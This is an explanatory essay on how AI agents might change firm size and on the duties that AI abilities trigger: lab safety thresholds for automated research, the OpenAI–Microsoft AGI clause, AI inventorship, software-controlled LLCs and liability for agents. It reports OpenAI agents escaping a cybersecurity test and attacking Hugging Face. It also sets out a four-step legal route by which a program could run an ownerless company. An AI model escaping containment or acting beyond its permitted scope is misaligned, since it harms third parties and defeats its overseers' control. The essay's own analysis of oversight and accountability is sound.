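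### Why firms exist

An AI that reached the Organisation level would affect the economy by making it cheaper to coordinate work, even if it never produced a new idea. The standard theory of how coordination costs shape firms comes from the British economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying each piece of work on the market has its own costs. The buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the work. Inside a firm, a manager can tell an employee what to do.

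Managing has costs too, and they tend to rise as a firm grows and its managers lose track of what everyone is doing. Under Coase's rule, as the Swiss business school IMD (2026) summarises it, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Suppose a bakery could pay an outside accountant £200 a month to run its payroll, but finding, briefing and checking the accountant would take £80 of the owner's time. An employee could do it for £190 in wages and £60 in supervision. The employee costs £250 in total and the accountant £280, so the bakery keeps the work in-house. If an AI agent takes over dealing with the accountant and cuts that cost to £20, the accountant becomes cheaper, at £220, so the work moves outside and the firm shrinks. But if the agent also cuts the cost of supervising the employee to £10, the employee costs only £200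 and the work stays in-house.

AI could lower both kinds of cost, so Coase's theory alone doesn't predict whether firms will shrink or grow. That depends on which cost falls further.

### The case for smaller firms

The National's *AI is showing the corporate world why small is beautiful* (2026) argues that AI is letting smaller firms compete, because a few people can now buy work that once required whole departments. Its examples include Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lovable reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launching, with 45 full-time employees. These figures come from Lovable itself, and The National chose successful companies as its examples.

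Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* cites a working paper by Kim and Koning, who found that new "AI-native" companies have about 25% fewer employees than their peers. Similarly, when broadband reached French firms in the 2000s, they spent more on outside contractors and employed people in a narrower range of jobs.

AI can also make the market more expensive to use. Noahpinion points out that an agent can check a payroll company's reputation in seconds, but a fraudster's agent can invent a company, its website and its satisfied customers just as quickly. If the bakery had to pay for a powerful model to tell real accountants from fake ones, it might prefer to keep its employee.

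A firm with few employees can still have high revenue. Lovable takes in far more money than most firms with 45 people. A start-up that replaces ten employees with agents becomes a customer of the companies that supply the model and the computing power. The number of small firms could therefore rise while a few suppliers take a growing share of those firms' earnings.

### The case for giant firms

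The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite prediction in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He argues that people who picture AI as a clever assistant overlook what a company could do if all its workers and managers were software. It could copy its best engineer, experience included, instead of spending years recruiting and training people. It could also copy its chief executive. A human boss can't attend to 200,000 employees, but copies of one AI boss could read every report, compare what they had learned and pass it on without the information that gets lost in meetings and memos.

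An automated firm could also copy a successful branch exactly, change one thing and keep whichever version works better. A human company that opens a branch in another country struggles to recreate whatever made the first one work. Patel applies Coase's theory and concludes that firms would probably become much larger. According to *The Death of the Middle*, Hadfield and Koh argue that firms' size is limited by slow transfer of knowledge, bureaucracy and employees who pursue their own interests, and that these obstacles come from human nature.

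Patel doesn't expect one firm to absorb the whole economy. A firm that makes everything for itself stops finding out whether outsiders could do it better, so it still needs profits and losses in a market to correct its plans.

Perfect copying also has the disadvantage of reproducing mistakes. A thousand human shop managers would make different errors, and head office could learn from the best managers, whereas a thousand copies of Luna, the agent that ran the gift shop in San Francisco, might all have ordered too many toilet-seat covers. Patel's argument depends on having an AI worth copying, and so far the trials of AI-run shops have not produced one.

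In 1945 the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central direction because much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know one place or one trade, and they can't easily pass it to a planner. AI weakens this objection, because a model can read millions of messages at once. But it can't read knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a baker's sense that the dough is too wet.

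### Small firms and holding companies together

Asirvatham and Mokski expect both trends in *The future of the firm*. They work at OpenAI, which published the essay on 28 October 2026, but they say the views are their own. They describe three ways AI could enter a firm: beneath people, which in effect promotes everyone to manager; beside people, as a colleague; or as a new layer between existing layers.

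Asirvatham and Mokski's main argument, according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, is that AI with a broader job is harder to build but easier for a firm to adopt. A firm has to persuade employees to use a narrow tool, whereas an executive can install a system that runs a whole department without asking many people to change how they work. Asirvatham and Mokski expect employees to gain more control over their work, small firms to multiply, and giant AI holding companies to appear.

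The essay draws on economic research but presents no new data. Its claim about adoption seems too simple, because a broader system needs more of the firm's knowledge and can do more damage when it fails. Andon Labs found it easy enough to put Luna in charge of a shop, but then had to remind Luna of its own rules.

### What firms have reported so far

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, that implies about 0.6% fewer workers.

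These answers could mean that AI saves little, or that firms need longer to reorganise around it. Executives who judge by profit could also miss a real gain. If every bakery in a town saves money by using agents, competition may force them all to cut prices, and customers would get the benefit.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies that develop software, and places each company on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies used AI in their regular software work only as an assistant (level 1). Four let agents do limited tasks (level 2), and one had agents that delegated to one another (level 3). None had reached level 4, where agents build complete software from a general request.

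Agents brought large savings on some tasks. One company cut the time it took to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours. But people still had to check the output, and the more the agents produced, the more there was to check. Agents also lacked knowledge that was scattered across companies' old documents, private programming languages and separate departments. One participant made a point close to Hayek's objection, saying it was unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, so a typical company may be further behind.

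None of this evidence refutes Patel's argument, which is about firms that don't exist yet. It comes from human-run firms that have added some AI, and in the companies that gave interviews, human checking is the slow step.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The accounts imply different winners and losers:

| If this happens | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|---|
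| AI researchers keep multiplying, and growth rises | Consumers; owners of AI models and chips | Researchers whose whole job AI can do | Economists, using Jones's equation |
| Slow steps hold research back | People and laboratories that do those steps | Investors who paid for much faster growth | Economists |
| Firms shrink | Founders with little money; suppliers of AI | Support staff and managers in large firms | The National and some economists |
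| Firms become giants | Owners of the largest firms | Smaller rivals; workers with fewer employers to choose from | Patel; Hadfield and Koh |
| Small firms and giants both multiply | Founders; owners of the holding companies | Medium-sized firms | Asirvatham and Mokski |

The bottleneck calculation is somewhat reassuring for workers. In the biology project, the technician who grows the cells becomes more valuable because everyone else is waiting for her, but only as long as no machine can do her job. If a firm could rent an agent that did all of a bookkeeper's work for £100 a month, few bookkeepers could go on earning £2,500.

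AI agents could help or hurt young workers. Asirvatham and Mokski began managing teams of agents at 24, when, they write, people usually take the meeting notes. But taking notes also teaches young people how the firm works. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a paper addressed to G20 ministers, warns that the usual routes into professions may erode before new ones develop. Firms could give juniors more responsibility but hire fewer of them. The paper also warns that incomes could diverge between workers who direct agents and workers whom agents manage. Luna's shop assistants already worked under an agent.

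Owners have the clearest prospect of gain. In a policy paper quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI warns that the gains could concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The company proposes taxes related to automated labour, trials of a four-day week at full pay, and a public fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen. It does not specify who would put money into the fund.

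## What rules and duties would such abilities trigger?

Taxes on automated labour and a public fund would need new laws, but some duties already depend on what AI can do. Several AI companies have promised safety measures once their models reach a certain level of ability. Laws on patents, companies and employment also apply to the use of AI agents, though nobody wrote them with agents in mind.

A rule that turns an ability into a duty needs a definition of the ability, a test, someone who decides whether a system has passed, and an action that must follow. Value-added tax in Britain works this way. A bakery must register for the tax once its accounts show taxable sales of more than £90,000 over 12 months. The owner first decides whether she has crossed that threshold, but a tax inspector can overrule her. She must also register if she expects to sell more than £90,000 in the next 30 days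 alone, so the duty can begin before the sales happen.

OpenAI's five levels, as the press reported them, are only roughly defined and carry no duties. OpenAI could therefore announce that it had reached the Organisation level without having to do anything differently.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues match each degree of autonomy with examples of the risks it brings. When people use AI as a tool, they may lose skills. They may trust an AI consultant too much, or grow attached to an AI collaborator. An AI expert that leads the work could displace many workers, and a fully autonomous agent might pursue goals that nobody intended. A hospital could use this list to decide what to check before giving a system more freedom. But the list doesn't cover how to test for each risk, who decides, or what must happen as a result.

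### Thresholds for automated AI research

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out duties that apply when AI reaches certain abilities. All three have thresholds for AI that does AI research, because such AI could bring every other danger sooner. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

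| Company and threshold | What the AI must do | Main duty | Declared reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | "Fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, or cause "dramatic acceleration" | Improve security, logging and testing; publish risk reports with outside review | Yes, in November 2026, based on expected models |
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Meet a security standard; reduce the risks before release | No known declaration by early October 2026 |
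| OpenAI, Critical | Improve itself through fully automated research | Halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards | No known declaration by early October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Protect the model from theft; argue that wide use is safe | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who improve AI, at similar cost | The same, with stronger security | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

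Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" has the most detailed definition. AI progress must run at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

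Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate would have to bring about 81-fold, not 18-fold.

OpenAI's thresholds are harder to apply. In September 2026 the company said it had an AI research intern, which sounds junior to the mid-career engineer described in its thresholds. But OpenAI wrote both descriptions, and neither includes a score that an outsider could check.

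The companies also make the decisions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards and senior management decides.

### Anthropic declares its threshold met

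Anthropic announced its decision in documents it had to file for investors before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

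The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about future models. Its forecast will be hard to check later, however, because the filing doesn't say which models it means or how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it had seen.

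Some of the required work was under way before the threshold was met. The policy says Anthropic's own staff should become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set this goal in February, with a deadline of January 2027, and met it on 6 October using an automated system. But the testing covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Another duty is to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

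The policy also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry. For example, a developer should show that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because rivals with weaker protections might then take the lead.

This is a large change from the policy's first version in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Otherwise, the decision to pause is mostly left to the company.

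On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* describes a trial rule that bars each new frontier model from research on more powerful models for its first 14 days, except for safety research. The threshold may have influenced these decisions, but the policy's list of duties did not require a six-week delay or a 14-day wait.

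### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, declaring AGI would have had commercial consequences for OpenAI. Microsoft invested in the company in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but not to AGI. Aguilera Briones recounts that OpenAI initially had the power to decide whether AGI had arrived, and stood to gain from declaring that it had.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor measure of general ability. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly by selling advertisements, while an AI system that cured several diseases might never qualify if the treatments were given away. The definition also required only the capability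 to make the money, so the companies could still have argued about whether a system had it.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI, and it would keep access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026, the companies changed the contract again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. It is unclear from the published terms why they made these changes or whether the panel still has a role. When OpenAI's president declared the AGI era in September, he could therefore say that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

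Microsoft and OpenAI added an outside judge to the clause in 2025 and removed most of its consequences six months later. They could renegotiate because both were parties to the contract. Aguilera Briones points out that a country that adopts a company's definition of AGI in its own rules has no comparable say when the company changes that definition.

### Can an AI system be an inventor?

Since 2018, patent offices have had to decide whether an AI system can be named as an inventor. That year, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler began applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor and said he had not invented either product himself.

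In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court ruled against Thaler. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", and the court held that this means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 and rejected Thaler's argument that owning the machine entitled him to its inventions, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf.

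Neither court ruled that people can't patent inventions they make with AI. The British judges said that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

The US patent office followed this distinction in guidance of November 2025, which replaced its advice from the year before. The new guidance treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment. A human inventor must have "conceived" the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The earlier guidance required the person to have made a significant contribution, judged by a test for dividing credit between joint inventors. The new guidance keeps that test only for cases with more than one human.

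Suppose a chemist types "find me a better battery electrolyte", and an AI system designs a molecule she has never thought of. She has a goal but probably not a definite idea of the molecule, so she may not be its inventor, and the AI can't be. If she had worked out the structure and used AI to predict its properties, she would qualify. Many cases will fall between these two. The patent office normally accepts the named inventors unless it has reason to doubt them, but a rival could still challenge the patent in court years later.

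The more convincingly a company argues in public that its AI reached the Innovator level by inventing a drug alone, the harder it is for the company to claim in a patent application that an employee conceived the drug.

### Could software control a company?

Company law generally requires companies to have human directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a "natural person". A British company must have at least one human director, aged 16 or over. An agent such as Luna, which managed the gift shop in San Francisco, could not legally be a Delaware director or fill the human director's place in a British company. A human director could ask an agent for advice, but British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement, and one who signed whatever the agent proposed might breach it.

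Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law leaves another route open. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that belongs to its "members" and doesn't need directors. The members can agree to run it almost any way they like. His method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement that tells the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides.
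3. She transfers the program and some money to the LLC.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue, so the program can in effect do these things through it. A model law that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that members can't change.

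The lawyer Matthew Scherer, among others, disputes this reading. A court could decide that an operating agreement needs members to agree to it, or that legislatures did not mean to allow ownerless companies when they left one rule off a list. Some states are stricter. Delaware, for example, normally dissolves an LLC with no members unless somebody arranges for a new one. Two LLCs might avoid this by each becoming the other's only member, though a judge might disregard that structure too. Banks and tax authorities usually want the name of a responsible human. No court appears to have tested the full arrangement, so nobody can be sure it would work.

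If it did, people who dealt with the company could lose money. Andon Market's three-year lease comes to $270,000, but by September the shop had only $60,000 left in its budget. If Luna controlled an ownerless LLC that ran out of money, the landlord could claim only the company's remaining assets. A careful landlord would ask for a human guarantor, as many already do with new businesses, but a pedestrian hit by the company's delivery van couldn't have arranged for one beforehand. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, who thinks such companies are possible, warned in 2018 that criminals could use them, since a court can't imprison a program.

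### Who pays when an agent breaks a promise?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the business that uses it is normally held responsible for what it does. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

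A contract can also be binding when no person has read it. Most American states have a law that lets software agents form contracts by themselves. In a case from Singapore, a fault in a trading platform made some customers' accounts buy cryptocurrency from another company's trading software at about 250 times the market price. The platform cancelled the trades. In 2020 the country's highest court ruled that this was a breach of contract, after considering what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the software. By the same logic, a café would probably have to pay for the 120 eggs that its agent ordered for a kitchen without a stove. It might try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but suppliers' terms often limit what they will pay.

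The employer is likewise responsible when an agent dismisses someone. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason except an illegal one, such as race or sex. If Luna's employee had claimed discrimination, the claim would have been against the business that employed them. European law is stricter about the process. With some exceptions, it gives people the right to refuse decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. Adding a token human check doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers were automated decisions because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Andon Labs would need to give a person real power to overrule the agent that manages its Stockholm café before the agent could safely dismiss a barista.

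### Should companies decide when their own duties begin?

Judges decide patent and employment disputes, but companies decide for themselves whether they have reached their research thresholds. Supporters say thresholds make companies prepare in time. OpenAI says it published its first framework in December 2023 to guide its planning, well before its models approached the abilities the framework describes. Anthropic's early completion of its testing goal is a small piece of evidence for the supporters' view.

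Critics reply that a vague threshold lets a company put off its duties. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High rather than Critical for cybersecurity risk. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works". In August, the company said it couldn't rule out Critical ability in a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this uncertainty and the attack made the company's work on safeguards during training more urgent.

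Outside checks have been weakest on automated research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none was listed as testing it for self-improvement. It calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A company can also change its own AI threshold, whereas a bakery whose sales approach £90,000 can't raise its tax threshold. Until early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had this ability, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. OpenAI reserves the right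 to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI (2025)*. There may be good reasons for both.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

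This is only weak evidence that Anthropic delayed its decision. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic also declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before its released models forced it to. But the declaration didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a halt, so OpenAI's leaders would have a stronger incentive to conclude they hadn't reached it.

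The usual check is review by outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the chief executive. The policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has itself crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so it is unclear whether that rule applies yet, although Anthropic does promise outside review in a separate list of duties.

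Laws could give evaluators more power. California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but lets them set their own thresholds. Mathur reports that Amodei wants to go further, with compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who can block the release and internal use of a dangerous model.

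An outside judge would still have to interpret the threshold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was very uncertain. It would not be enough to trigger a duty if an evaluator first had to prove a doubling, but the duty would begin at once if the company had to prove that no doubling had occurred. Putting the burden of proof on the company would sometimes delay a model for no good reason, so it would suit light duties, such as keeping better logs, more than a complete halt. Anthropic's policy similarly says that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties.
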